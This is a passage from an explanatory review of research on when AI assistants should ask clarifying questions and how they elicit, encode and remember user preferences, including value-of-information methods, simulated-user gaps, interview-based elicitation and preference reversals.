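To estimate the worth of asking, the model writes five candidate questions. It simulates 25 answers by responding to each question as a user who fits each of the five guesses in turn. After each answer, it updates the weights, then drafts and scores a new reply. The worth of asking a question is the average score after it, minus a penalty for the messages. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues use "value of information" for the whole expected result after an answer (10 for the traveller) instead of the improvement (3), but both measures lead to the same decisions.

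The penalty for a message depends on its length. A user might set a limit of 100 words for each message from the assistant and 50 for each of their own. Messages within the limit have no penalty, and the penalty then rises steadily to 1 for a message twice as long as the limit.

If the user can correct a reply, the method adds the expected benefit of a correction to the worth of replying now. It assumes the probability of a correction is 1 minus the weight of the most likely guess. For the traveller, that probability is 0.3, and a correction leads to a booking worth 10 − 2 = 8. The worth of acting first is therefore 7 + 0.3 × 8 = 9.4, as before. The method asks its best question if asking is worth more than replying, and repeats the procedure after the user answers.

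### What REVOIR achieved

The researchers first tested REVOIR on CondAmbigQA, a collection of 2,000 ambiguous questions with several possible meanings for each. A language model played the user, and a language model graded the final reply from 0 to 1. The competing methods included:

- replying at once without asking anything;
- ReAct, a standard method in which a model writes out its reasoning before each action;
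- a version of ReAct that generates several responses and takes a majority vote on whether to ask;
- a version of REVOIR that maximises expected information gain;
- asking until uncertainty falls below a threshold;
- a model fine-tuned, or trained further, to ask clarifying questions.

With GPT-5.4-mini, an OpenAI model, the two methods based on uncertainty gave replies about as good as REVOIR's but needed 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. ReAct asked very few questions, and its replies were worse.

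The differences were smaller with Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model from Meta. Replying at once scored 0.49, and a model that knew the correct answer but had to phrase it itself scored 0.62, so there was little room for improvement. REVOIR and ReAct both scored 0.54 with about four questions. Voting over 20 responses scored 0.56, above REVOIR's best result of 0.55, but voting can require two to four times as much computation and does not adjust when asking a question becomes more burdensome.

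REVOIR had a clearer advantage when users could correct a wrong reply. With Llama-3.1-8B, it scored 0.57 after an average of 3.6 clarifications, counting both questions and corrections. The version that maximised information scored 0.58 but needed 6.9. Allowing corrections reduced the total number of clarifications for REVOIR but increased it for all the other methods.

The researchers also ran ReAct with GPT-5.4-mini at five settings of reasoning effort, which control how much the model thinks before it responds. At settings above "low", it asked very few questions, and its replies did not improve consistently. Models from other companies behaved similarly. The models seem to have used the extra reasoning mostly to try to write a better reply, rather than to check whether they had understood the request.

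The second test, ADAPT, involves preparing meals in a simulated home with more than 230 objects. The simulated user has preferences, such as "use non-dairy milk" or "serve beverages first", that the assistant doesn't know at the start. Using Llama-3.1-70B, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of preferences. A model fine-tuned for the task satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. REVOIR also scored about six points higher than an assistant that always asked, so the other methods' lower scores were not due to asking too few questions.

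REVOIR's instructions included examples of other people's preferences, which helped it reach that result by giving it a better starting belief. Without them, it satisfied 50–52%, about the same as the assistant that always asked, but with one-eleventh as many questions. The researchers had set the penalty for each question close to zero, so saving the user effort had almost no influence on when REVOIR stopped asking. It stopped because it estimated that further answers would help little.

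REVOIR looks only one question ahead, so it can miss a question whose answer is useful only in combination with another. In the ADAPT test, it also had to ask all its questions before starting to cook, but a person might not think of a preference until the assistant reaches for the milk.

The users in these conversations were simulated. For the ambiguous questions, human raters agreed with the simulated user about whether to accept a reply in 72 of 89 cases. REVOIR also remained fairly robust when the simulated user was inattentive. But REVOIR also relies on simulated answers to choose its questions, so it could misjudge a question's value if real people answer differently.

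### Coding agents that ask

Software development is a useful test because programmers often leave out details that an agent cannot find in the existing code. Scale AI reports that coding agents with complete information solved 80–90% of problems within three attempts. When some information was missing and the agents could ask a person for it, the best solved only about 30%. *Ambig-SWE* (2025) reports that models struggled to distinguish complete instructions from incomplete ones, but improved by up to 74% when they interacted with the user.

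In *Ask or Assume?*, Edwards and Schuster (2026) divided the work between two agents. One reads the record of the work so far and looks for missing information, while the other explores and edits the code. Using Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, the pair solved 69.4% of tasks with incomplete instructions, while a single agent that could also ask questions solved 61.2%. According to *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (2026), an article on the study, an agent that could not ask solved 54.8%, and one with complete instructions solved 70.4%. The pair therefore made up almost all of the drop caused by the missing details.

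The timing of the questions may help explain this. The single agent asked 44% of its questions late in the task, after it had committed to an approach, while the pair asked most of its questions in the early and middle stages. The pair asked nothing on 31% of tasks, and on those it did about as well as the agent that could not ask, so staying silent did little harm. With Kimi K2.6, the pair averaged nearly three times as many questions on the tasks where it asked any, but solved the same share of tasks overall.

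This system relies on the model to judge when to ask. *CONTRA* (2026) reports that this approach often misses necessary questions. CONTRA instead generates many candidate questions and keeps those whose answers would change what the agent does, which is close to checking that the value of information is above zero. With a limit of five questions, it struck the best balance between asking necessary questions and avoiding unnecessary ones for all four models tested.

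An agent may also be uncertain because it doesn't know how to do the task. *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents* (Suri, Mathur and colleagues) separates this from uncertainty about what the user wants. The distinction is useful because a user who wants a window seat can say so, but usually can't tell the agent how to operate the airline's booking system.

### Which missing facts matter

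Tang and colleagues built a test called Ask2Decide that can measure exactly how much each answer to an agent's question is worth. A coding test shows whether the finished program works, but doesn't measure this. Ask2Decide's 43 tasks involve planning such things as delivery routes, work shifts and production. An operator knows facts that are missing from the agent's records, and a solver calculates what each fact is worth by computing the best plan with and without it.

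The loss of a plan is 0 if it is the best possible and 1 if nobody could carry it out. A workable plan that costs 20% more than the best has a loss of 0.2, and the loss never exceeds 1. Suppose the agent does not know whether a certain fact is true. Let $\ell_0(x)$ be the loss of plan $x$ if the fact is false and $\ell_1(x)$ its loss if the fact is true. The minimax regret of not knowing is

$$\Delta = \min_x \max\{\ell_0(x),\, \ell_1(x)\}.$$

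The solver computes $\Delta$ by taking the worse of the two losses for each plan and finding the smallest of these values. If the same plan is best in both cases, $\Delta$ is zero and there is no reason to ask.

Unlike the value of information, minimax regret does not depend on how likely the fact is. In the Lisbon flight example, either booking could be worthless, so the regret would be 1 whether the chance that the traveller wanted the shortest flight was 30% or 1%. This makes the measure useful when nobody knows the probabilities, but an assistant that relied on it alone would ask about many unlikely possibilities.

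In one task, the agent plans door-to-door rides with two vehicles. According to the records, vehicle 1 can return as late as 11:40, but today it has to be back by 10:00. An agent that knows only the records has a regret of 0.353 from not knowing this. Vehicle 2 has to be back by 10:40, but the same plan is best with or without this limit, even though it sounds just as important. Tang and colleagues call such a fact a twin. Twins make it possible to tell whether an agent is asking about what matters or about everything.

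A fact can also affect the result without being worth a question. In a task about blending sweets, an outdated price for glucose syrup makes the expected profit 3,250 dollars instead of 2,800. The best blend is the same at both prices, so asking would improve the profit forecast but not the decision. An outdated price for maltose does change the best blend.

The importance of a fact may depend on what else the agent knows. Learning that each passenger has a limit of 25 minutes makes no difference to the vehicle plan if the agent otherwise knows only the records. Once the agent knows all the other missing facts, not knowing the limit leads to a regret of 0.141. A method that looks one question ahead, as REVOIR does, could easily fail to ask about this limit at the start.

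The agents could ask questions before submitting a plan, and then revise it up to twice if the operator rejected it. The operator, a language model in the main experiment, answered questions about specific objects, such as "When does vehicle 1 have to be back?", but not general ones like "Any other constraints?" This rule kept agents from collecting every fact at once. It also made the task harder than many real conversations, in which a dispatcher would answer the general question.

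The agents' first plans were unworkable far more often when facts were missing than when the agents had them all from the start. The table shows the average loss of the first plan in both conditions and the share of relevant facts and twins that each agent learned before submitting that plan.

| Model | Questions per task | Loss when it had to ask | Loss with all facts | Relevant facts learned | Twins learned |
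|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 0.60 | 0.03 | 52% | 41% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 0.80 | 0.06 | 39% | 32% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 0.82 | 0.26 | 43% | 38% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 0.98 | 0.17 | 3% | 0% |

GPT-6.1 Sol could plan almost perfectly once it had the facts, so nearly all of its loss came from failing to obtain them. It was only slightly more likely to learn a fact that mattered than one that didn't. On 17 larger tasks, it asked more questions, about 11 per task, but learned 37% of the relevant facts and 39% of their irrelevant counterparts. An agent should do better if, before asking, it works out which unknown facts could change its plan. GPT-6.1 Sol already has a solver it could use to check this, at least for the possibilities it thinks of.

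Rejections helped every model. GLM-5.3 Flash asked almost no questions, yet its average loss fell from 0.98 to 0.62 after revisions. Gemini and DeepSeek nearly caught up with GPT-6.1 Sol, and all three finished with losses of 0.42–0.45. A test that scored only the final plan would therefore show little about how well a model asks questions. In real work, a rejected plan also takes up the operator's time, and an unworkable plan may go ahead if nobody notices the problem.

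### Why simulated users mislead

Researchers use simulated users because real conversations are slow and expensive. To see whether people behave differently, Tang and colleagues had 19 participants play the operator in 79 sessions covering 22 of the tasks. After a wrong plan, people left out the fact needed to correct it in 43% of their replies, often saying only that the plan was wrong. An ordinary simulated operator left out the fact in 7% of its replies and wrote longer messages, averaging 35 characters against 24 for people.

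This difference affects the choice between asking first and correcting later. Suppose a task has the same numbers as the flight to Lisbon, but a wrong result could have many causes, so the assistant needs an explanation to fix it. Each request for a correction subtracts 2 from the value of the outcome, and the assistant has to repeat the request until the person explains what is wrong. If 7% of replies leave out the explanation, correcting a wrong result subtracts 2/0.93 ≈ 2.2 on average, and acting first is worth about 9.4. If 43% leave it out, correcting a wrong result subtracts 2/0.57 ≈ 3.5 on average, and acting first is worth about 8.9, slightly less than the 9 from asking. An assistant tuned on the simulated user would therefore act too soon with real people.

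Larger studies of customer service have found similar differences. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulated users on 165 airline and shopping tasks. The same agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% of the time with simulated users. People wrote short messages much more often and were less polite. A person might begin with "Hi, I need help with a return under Sarah", while a simulated user would supply a full name, email address, order number and date. The agent then doesn't have to ask for these details, although a test of clarification should measure its ability to ask.

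More capable models were not reliably better at imitating people. Zhou and colleagues also described the differences to a model and told it to behave more like a real customer. Its behaviour became more realistic in some ways, but its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on a 100-point scale.

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that the choice of simulated user alone changed an agent's success rate by up to nine percentage points. People in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria then completed 18 shopping tasks with the agent, chosen to range evenly from 0% to 100% success with a simulated user. The agent succeeded 45.2% of the time with participants in the United States, close to the simulated average of 50%. But these similar averages hid large errors in both directions. With people, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks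 it had never completed with the simulated user, and only 39.0% of the time on tasks it had completed in 60% of simulated runs. Part of these differences may be due to chance, because each task's simulated success rate came from only five runs.

The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of the time with speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among participants aged 55 or over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%. The simulated success rates were also less accurate for speakers of African American Vernacular English, so a developer who tested only with the simulated user would miss much of this gap.

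The causes of failure also differed between simulated and real users. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations of each kind and attributed 49% of the failures with simulated users to the agent alone, compared with 24% of those with real users. The user's side of the conversation caused 62% of the failures with real users, for example through a misunderstanding or a request that the person only partly followed up. Developers who study simulated failures may therefore work on how the agent carries out instructions and overlook that it needs to get better at noticing incomplete ones.

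Data from real conversations can make a simulator more realistic. Tang and colleagues used their participants' replies to set how often a simulated operator rejects a plan, how much it reveals and how long its messages are. After a wrong plan, the simulated operator then left out the fact needed to correct it in 48% of replies, close to the 43% for human participants. Switching from the ordinary simulator to this one raised some scores and lowered others, but with both simulators, agents did far worse when they had to ask for the facts. Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons, then having people repeat a smaller set of tasks, including easy and hard ones, to check whether the same agents still do better.

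## Asking in ordinary language and using the answers

To calculate how useful a question would be, a machine needs a list of things the person might want. In older forms of preference elicitation, a researcher usually wrote that list. The person might compare options from a fixed set, such as pairs of flats, while a program worked out which features explained the choices. Or the person might rate the features directly, such as 7 out of 10 for price and 9 for location, and a formula used the ratings as weights. In a refinement called active learning, the program picks the example likely to provide the most information about the person's preferences.

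These methods give a program numbers it can use at once, but they miss anything that isn't on the list. For *I Want It That Way*, Lawless, Schoeffer and colleagues (2023) asked 64 employees of a technology company to keep a diary of the meetings they scheduled in one week. A calendar tool suggested times, and the employees wrote down what they would have preferred. Just over half of their 211 statements concerned the day or the time of day. Others concerned a room big enough for everyone, a five-minute break between meetings, or which colleagues could miss the meeting. A form with a field for each of these would be long and would still leave out something the next person wanted.

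Examples can also be ambiguous. Someone who likes three articles about tennis might follow the professional tour or want to improve their own serve. A written description can settle this, but only if the writer thinks to mention it.

### GATE: a language model as interviewer

Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, had a language model interview people about what they wanted. They call the approach generative active task elicitation (GATE). An interview produces a transcript $s$, from which a model $\hat f(s)$ predicts the judgements $f$ that the person would make. The ideal interview minimises the expected value of

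$$\alpha\, C(s) + \beta\, A(f, \hat f(s)),$$

where $C$ is the person's effort, $A$ is the distance between the predictions and the person's real judgements, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how much each matters. GATE does not calculate any of this. It gives GPT-4 the questions and answers so far and asks for the most informative next question, with instructions to keep it short and cover something new.

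The researchers tested three kinds of question. In the first, the model invented examples for the person to judge, such as an article on fusion cooking. In the second, it asked yes-or-no questions, such as whether the person enjoyed reading about health. In the third, it asked open questions, such as what the person did in their free time and why. People could answer all three at any length. The researchers had also tried unrestricted conversation, but the model repeated itself or focused on the latest remark and neglected the overall task.

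GPT-4 then uses the transcript as a description of the person's preferences and estimates the probability that they would say yes to a new case, such as a headline. Its score is the probability it gave to the person's real answer, so an estimate of 0.8 scores 0.8 if the person says yes and 0.2 if they say no. The researchers recalculated the score for each minute of the interview and added up the gains over a model with no information about the person, so a method did better if it learned the person's preferences early.

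There were three tasks:

- **News:** predicting which of 16 articles the person would want to read.
- **Moral reasoning:** predicting in which of 28 situations the person would find it acceptable to steal a loaf of bread.
- **Email addresses:** predicting which of 54 strings the person would accept as a well-formed address. This concerns what people think the rules are more than what they prefer.

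Li and colleagues preregistered the experiment: they published their analysis plan in advance, so they could not choose a more flattering one afterwards. Each of the 388 participants used one method for up to five minutes and then judged every test case. Each combination of method and task had between 19 and 31 participants. Some participants wrote a description of their preferences instead of being interviewed. In the news task, others labelled real articles that the program chose either at random or for variety.

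Open questions led to significantly better predictions than any of the older methods in the news and email tasks. In moral reasoning, they only matched written descriptions. A rule about a single act may be easier to describe in a paragraph than one's interests across all the news. The experiment could also have missed a modest difference, since it had only about 30 people per method. Part of GATE's advantage was speed. On predictions made after the full five minutes, GATE was generally still ahead, but often not by a statistically significant margin.

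People who wrote descriptions of their preferences tended to overestimate how complete those descriptions were. In the news task, they rated their coverage at 5.3 out of 7 before seeing the test articles and 3.9 afterwards. In the email task, predictions were slightly worse with their descriptions than with no information. One participant wrote that an address should end in .com or co.uk, then accepted one ending in .edu. People generally found the interviews no more demanding than writing, and often less so.

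The results also depend on the model that reads the transcript. When the researchers used the newer GPT-4o instead of GPT-4 to make the predictions, open questions kept their lead in the news task but fell behind in the email task. One participant had answered "no" when asked whether an address should contain a full stop after the @ sign, but later accepted an ordinary address that had one. GPT-4 correctly predicted that the participant would accept the address, while GPT-4o wrongly predicted a rejection based on the earlier answer.

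Mixtral, an open model, did about as well as GPT-4 as an interviewer in the news task, but it tended to stay on one topic. After one participant mentioned post-apocalyptic fiction, it asked about little else for more than ten questions. When the participant asked to talk about running instead, it asked whether they had read about running as preparation for emergencies.

### Adding explicit probabilities

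An interviewer that fixates like this has no record of which preferences are still uncertain. *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (Handa, Gal and colleagues, 2024) addresses this with a hybrid called OPEN, in which a language model handles the wording and a separate statistical model tracks the person's preferences and chooses the questions.

The language model first lists ten features that might matter, such as whether an article discusses science, and ranks them by likely importance. The statistical model starts with a probability distribution for the weight $\theta_i$ that the person gives each feature, and allows for more variation between people on higher-ranked features. It then considers every comparison between two imaginary articles with two features each. Ten features make 45 such articles and 990 comparisons. The statistical model selects the comparison with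 the highest expected information gain, and the language model turns it into a readable question with two sample articles.

The person chooses A or B. For someone with weights $\theta$, the probability of choosing A is

$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta \cdot \phi(A) - \theta \cdot \phi(B))}},$$

where $\phi$ lists the features of each article. Suppose a reader's weights are 1.0 for science, −0.4 for celebrities, 0.8 for politics and 0.4 for travel. An article on science and celebrities scores 0.6 and one on politics and travel scores 1.2, so this reader would choose the first about 35% of the time. OPEN holds many candidate sets of weights at once. After each answer, it reweights them by Bayes' rule and draws new candidates close to the likelier ones. To predict a choice between real articles, the language model fills in their features and the formula does the rest.

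Handa and colleagues tested OPEN on 15 pairs of *New York Times* articles, with about 40 people for each version. Because they swapped the parts separately, the experiment shows what each one contributes:

- With the same questions and answers, the statistical model predicted people's choices better than GPT-4 did from the transcript.
- With the statistical model making the predictions, the comparisons it had chosen worked better than comparisons GPT-4 had thought up.
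- When people saw the raw lists of features instead of a worded question, the predictions became significantly worse. One participant reported being "thoroughly confused".

The exact weights also mattered. Participants ranked the ten features themselves at the end, and those rankings predicted their choices poorly. This is a reason not to rely on what people say matters most to them, even when they are sincere.

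OPEN captures a narrower range of preferences than GATE. It is limited to its original ten features and accepts only A or B as an answer, so a reader can't explain that science articles are fine unless they are about medicine. When GPT-4 made the predictions, open questions worked far better than comparisons. The full version of OPEN still did better than open questions, but Handa and colleagues suggest future work on a system that updates weights from free-form answers, which might do better than either. They tested only news recommendation. Where some mistakes matter more than others, the value of information would be a better way to choose the comparison.

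PEBOL, a hybrid by Austin, Korikov and colleagues from the same year, accepts answers in ordinary language. It keeps a belief about how much the person would like each item, such as a film. After each answer, a model that judges whether one text implies another compares the answer with the item descriptions, and PEBOL uses the result to update its beliefs. A statistical rule then picks an item to ask about, and a language model writes the question. One rule, Thompson sampling, draws a random guess from the current beliefs and picks the item that would be best if the guess were right. Another, the upper confidence bound, favours items that could still be very good. Both rules direct questions towards items the person may choose, so PEBOL asks fewer questions about exactly how much someone dislikes horror films.

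### Training models to ask

GATE and OPEN use language models without further training. Developers can also train a model to ask better questions, but ordinary training on human ratings mostly rewards each reply on its own.

Several methods judge a question by what follows it. In STaR-GATE, by Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues (2024), one model questions another that plays a person with a hidden profile. A third model, which can see the profile, writes a good final answer, and the questioner is trained on the questions that made this answer more likely. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2025) simulate the next turns of a conversation and judge a clarifying question by the answer it leads to. CollabLLM, by Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), simulates how the conversation might continue after each reply, and its reward accounts for the user's effort as well as the final result. All three train with simulated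 users, so a model may learn to ask questions that suit a patient, articulate simulator better than a real person.

*Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* (Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues, 2025) presents a method, developed at Google, that needs no reward. It adapts an idea from image generators, which learn to restore pictures that a program has gradually covered with noise. The method uses a written profile of someone's taste in films in place of the picture.

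In the first stage, a large model sorts the profile from general to specific and writes a question for each piece of information. It then deletes the pieces one at a time, starting with the most specific. From one profile, it first deletes the person's limited interest in animated musicals, then their favourite directors, then their taste for silly humour, and finally their favourite genres. Each deletion produces a training example that pairs the remaining profile with the question that would recover the missing piece. In the second stage, a smaller model, Gemma 7B, learns to produce that question from the incomplete profile. Starting with an empty profile, it therefore asks about genres first and special effects much later.

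The test measured how much of a simulated user's profile the model could recover by asking up to ten questions. Scores on two standard measures of text overlap rose after training, ROUGE from 0.40 to 0.68 and BLEU from 0.28 to 0.49. The model asked fewer repetitive questions when its record included its earlier questions as well as the answers.

The gain is large, but the test was limited. The simulated user was another copy of Gemma, which the researchers trained on data from the same procedure, and no real viewers took part. The training also treats every line of a profile as worth recovering, whether or not it would change which film the system recommends. Methods that take later turns into account avoid this problem if the simulated conversation ends in a real task.

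### Three ways to use an answer

Once the person has answered, the system has to use the answer in the decision. GATE leaves the answer as text, OPEN converts it into weights, and a scheduling program can convert it into a constraint, a condition that each option either meets or fails.

An employee in the diary study wrote, "I need to meet before I pick my child up." Suppose the pick-up is at 15:00. The table shows the sentence in all three forms.

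| Form | What the system uses | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Text in the prompt | The sentence itself | A fixed rule for how much the sentence counts, so the same words may affect two decisions differently |
| Weight | −5 points if the meeting ends after 15:00 | The reason, and the force of "need", because other advantages can outweigh 5 points |
| Constraint | "Ends by 15:00": true or false | The reason, and the difference between ending at 15:05 and at 18:00 |

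Keeping the employee's answer as text preserves the most information. If the employee later mentions that a grandparent is collecting the child on Thursday, a language model that still has the sentence can work out that Thursday afternoon is free, which a program that has only the number or the condition cannot do. But the language model also has to find the best time itself, perhaps among hundreds of possibilities, whereas a solver can check every one.

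Lawless and colleagues combined a form with ordinary language in MeetMate, an experimental scheduling assistant. The user first enters the attendees and the length of the meeting in the form. MeetMate then suggests a time, and the user replies in ordinary language. MeetMate uses a form for the first step because people often leave these details out of their requests. In the diary study, 57% of initial requests omitted the length and 28% omitted the time frame.

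A language model reads each reply and decides whether to add a constraint, delete one, change its priority, send a message or suggest a new time. Before adding a constraint, it checks whether the system has the necessary information. The sentence about the child would fail this check, since it doesn't give the time of the pick-up, and the assistant could then ask. If the information is there, the model writes a short Python function $f_i$ that returns 1 for times that meet the constraint and 0 for the rest. The solver picks the time $t$ with the highest total,

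$$t^* = \arg\max_t \sum_i w_i f_i(t).$$

The weights $w_i$ come from an ordered list, so the user never has to supply numbers. Each constraint always takes precedence over those below it. Weights of 4, 2 and 1 would achieve this for three constraints, because each is larger than the sum of the ones after it. Suppose the list puts ending by 15:00 first, having a colleague named Anton attend second, and starting after 10:00 third. A 14:00 meeting without Anton scores 4 + 1 = 5, and a 15:30 meeting with him scores 2 + 1 = 3. A 9:30 meeting with him scores highest, at 4 + 2 = 6.

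The wording of a request determines how high it ranks on the list. In one of the researchers' examples, a constraint ranked first when the user introduced it with "need" and fourth when the user introduced it with "if possible". Ranking preserves some of the information about how strongly the user wants something, which a plain true-or-false condition loses. However, it doesn't allow for trade-offs, since no number of lower constraints can outweigh a higher one.

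To test the translation, the researchers compared the model's functions with ones that software engineers had written for preferences from the diaries. With GPT-4, 97% of the functions ran. Those functions accepted 94% of the time slots they should have, and 96% of the slots they accepted were correct. The check for missing information was less reliable, at about 80%.

These results depended on first reducing each statement to a brief instruction. The models had trouble with long sentences that included an explanation, and without this step GPT-4's functions found only 90% of the acceptable times. Removing the reason therefore made the translation more accurate, but it also removed the information that would show when the constraint no longer applies. A system could avoid this conflict by keeping the original sentence with the function.

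Ten people then used MeetMate with GPT-3, and the researchers counted 14 errors by the language model. Six were faulty code, such as a reversed inequality that turned "after 11" into "before 11". Two came from interpreting a word differently from the user. One person expected "afternoon" to mean a start after 13:00, but the function accepted any meeting that ended after noon. Better models should write faulty code less often, but differences in interpretation will persist as long as people use words differently, unless the system asks what the user means or shows its interpretation.

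Users could see neither the code nor the list of constraints, so they had trouble working out what had gone wrong. When a reversed inequality spoiled a request to meet within 24 hours, one participant developed an elaborate but wrong theory about how the program counted time. Others reworded their request, and one wrote the same preference four different ways. Misreading a sentence does more harm when the sentence is turned into a constraint than when it is kept as text, because the solver enforces the mistake exactly and the right option never appears among the suggestions.

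### Remembering preferences between sessions

A person who books meetings every week doesn't want to explain each time that they can't meet during the school run. *MULTISESSIONCOLLAB* (Mehri, Kargupta and colleagues, 2026) studied whether an assistant can carry preferences over from one conversation to the next. The preferences it studied are about how the assistant should communicate, such as giving short answers, showing each step or comparing several approaches.

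After every session, the assistant reviews the conversation and updates its notes on what the user prefers, when each preference applies and what satisfies it. The assistant receives all the notes at the start of the next session, and a language model picks out the relevant ones at each turn. After twenty sessions, the notes averaged 216 tokens (words or parts of words), compared with about 21,700 for the conversations.

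The researchers created 100 simulated users with three preferences each. Every user worked through 20 problems in each of five subject areas, including mathematics, logic and medicine. When a reply violated a preference, the user objected and refused to learn from it until the assistant complied. The table shows the average results for Llama 3.3 70B. Mem0 is an existing memory system that mostly stores facts from the conversation.

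| What the assistant had | Problems solved | Objections per session | Messages per session |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 41.8% | 2.98 | 16.0 |
| Mem0 | 43.3% | 2.19 | 15.1 |
| Notes on preferences | 46.4% | 1.96 | 14.5 |
| The user's true preferences | 46.3% | 1.61 | 14.2 |

The model solved as many problems with the notes as with the true list of preferences, perhaps because the notes also recorded how to satisfy each preference. But when the simulated users had no preferences, the same model solved 62%. Most of the loss therefore came from the difficulty of following preferences while solving a problem, and better memory would not remove it. The loss also depends on the strict rule about objections, since a real person can learn from an answer that is longer than they wanted.

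Giving the assistant the full record of past conversations was worse than giving it nothing. On medical questions, its success rate fell from 45.8% to 44.1%, while the notes raised it to 50.0%. With so much text to read, the assistant often lost track of the conversation.

The quality of the notes mattered. Qwen 2.5 7B, a smaller model, solved slightly fewer problems with its own notes than without them. The researchers then trained it to write better notes. During training, another model compared the notes with the messages in which the user had objected, and rewarded notes that covered every objection without inventing preferences. Qwen's success rate with notes rose to 39.6%, compared with 36.2% without them.

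Nineteen people also used the assistant in series of three sessions, with and without memory. In the third session, they rated their satisfaction on coding tasks 3.9 out of 5 with memory and 2.6 without. When the three sessions covered writing, mathematics and coding, the ratings were 4.3 and 2.5. But some participants found the assistant less personal when the type of task changed, and said it followed a preference better when they repeated it than when the assistant relied on its notes.

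The researchers had assigned these participants, like the simulated users, a set of preferences to keep throughout. Mehri and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments therefore don't show what happens when a preference changes or applies only in some situations. They instruct the model to keep useful information from earlier sessions when it updates the notes, but give it no rule for when a preference should expire.

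For the employee with the school run, an assistant might shorten the original sentence to "prefers meetings before 15:00". That note becomes outdated when the child starts taking the bus. It is too general if the employee collects the child only on Tuesdays, and the assistant might also wrongly apply it to a dinner with friends. In each case, the assistant leaves out suitable times, and the employee may never find out that they were available.

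A remembered preference can also stop the assistant from asking when it should. With the values from the Lisbon flight example (10 for the right result, 0 for a wrong one and 1 for the burden of asking), checking an old preference is worthwhile only if there is more than a 10% chance that it no longer applies. If the real chance is 30% but the assistant puts it at 2%, it will skip the question and, if the preference has changed, repeat the same mistake every week. The assistant should become less confident in a preference as time passes or when the situation differs from the one in which the person expressed it. Keeping the date and the person's original sentence would help it judge both. Two participants in the MeetMate study wanted the assistant to learn from their past behaviour, but also wanted to be able to adjust what it had learned.

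## Preferences that form or change during the conversation

People often work out what they want while they are being asked about it, so their answers depend partly on how the question is asked. Psychologists have known this since the early 1970s and call such preferences constructed. Most elicitation methods assume that the person already has a preference, but an assistant that helps someone choose can shape the preferences it has to learn. This makes it harder to say what serving that person would mean.

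### One pair of bets, two opposite answers

In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) asked 173 students about pairs of bets. In one pair, the safer bet gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The riskier bet gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. The two bets were worth almost the same on average, at $3.95 and $3.94. The students first chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. About an hour later they saw the bets one at a time, imagined owning a ticket for each, and named the lowest price at which they would sell it.

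Someone who would rather play the safer of two bets should ask at least as much to sell it as to sell the riskier one. Yet 127 of the students (73%) put a higher price on the riskier bet in every pair where they had chosen the safer one. The opposite reversal, choosing the riskier bet but putting a higher price on the safer one, was rare, and 83% of the students never made it. Indifference doesn't explain the reversals, because students who reversed had rated their preferences just as strong when choosing as consistent students had rated theirs.

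Lichtenstein and Slovic argue that reversals happen because people who have to name a price start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards, usually by too little. A $16 prize gives them a much higher starting point than a $4 prize. People choosing between two bets have no such starting point, and they give more weight to the chance of winning. Later experiments support this explanation. Slovic reports in *The Construction of Preference* that reversals fell from 41% to 24% when the prizes were things like a cinema pass or a dinner for two, which are harder to convert into a price.

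The effect persisted when people gambled with their own money. *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* (1972), by the same two researchers, describes a game in a Las Vegas casino that 44 people played to the end. The players chose the safer of two favourable bets 229 times, and in 185 of those cases (81%) they later put a higher price on the riskier one.

People can lose money by acting on inconsistent preferences. Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed a student who had chosen the safer of two bets three times. Each time, he had priced the safer bet at 400 points, but he had priced the riskier one at 500, 650 and 550. If he acted on his last answers, he would pay 550 points for the riskier bet, swap it for the safer one because he preferred it, and sell that for 400. He would lose 150 points without playing either bet, and the same trades could then be repeated.

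Economists tried hard to make the reversals disappear. Slovic reports that David Grether and Charles Plott designed experiments to address thirteen possible objections to the finding, but the reversals remained. Other researchers finally eliminated them in markets where people traded repeatedly, saw the results and paid heavily for being inconsistent. Few decisions that people make with an AI system meet these conditions. For example, a traveller who books one flight never finds out what the other would have been like.

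These findings matter for how an assistant asks about preferences. To learn how bad a late arrival would be for a traveller, it could offer pairs of flights to choose from or ask how many euros the traveller would pay to avoid the delay. The experiments with bets suggest that the traveller will give money more weight when answering the second question. If the assistant treats both answers as slightly inaccurate readings of a single $\theta$, asking more questions of the same form will not solve the problem, because the errors are all in the same direction. It would do better to ask in both forms and, if the answers conflict, show the traveller the conflict.

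The conversation before a question can also affect the answer. Pilli and Nallur (2026), in *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings*, had 1,648 people make six classic decisions through a chatbot. For instance, the chatbot described the distance to a restaurant in either miles or minutes, or presented one option as the existing arrangement. Both kinds of presentation influenced what people chose. Before the decision, the chatbot had asked some people simple questions about their preferences, such as whether they liked pop music, and had asked others to compare a series of artists, each described by reference to earlier ones. The harder conversation demanded more mental effort and made some of the biases stronger. A long interview can therefore make the next answer less reliable, an effect that the usual formulas for the value of a question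 leave out.

Constructed preferences may also be short-lived. Simon (2008) found that changes in people's preferences during a decision had faded a week later in one experiment and within 15 minutes in a second. An assistant that records a preference straight after a decision may therefore store one that the person will soon no longer hold.

Not every preference is open to change during a conversation. Someone with a nut allergy will want to avoid nuts however the assistant phrases the question. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews research on how making a choice changes what people like afterwards, and reports that this happens mostly when their initial preferences were weak or uncertain.

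### A shopper who doesn't yet know

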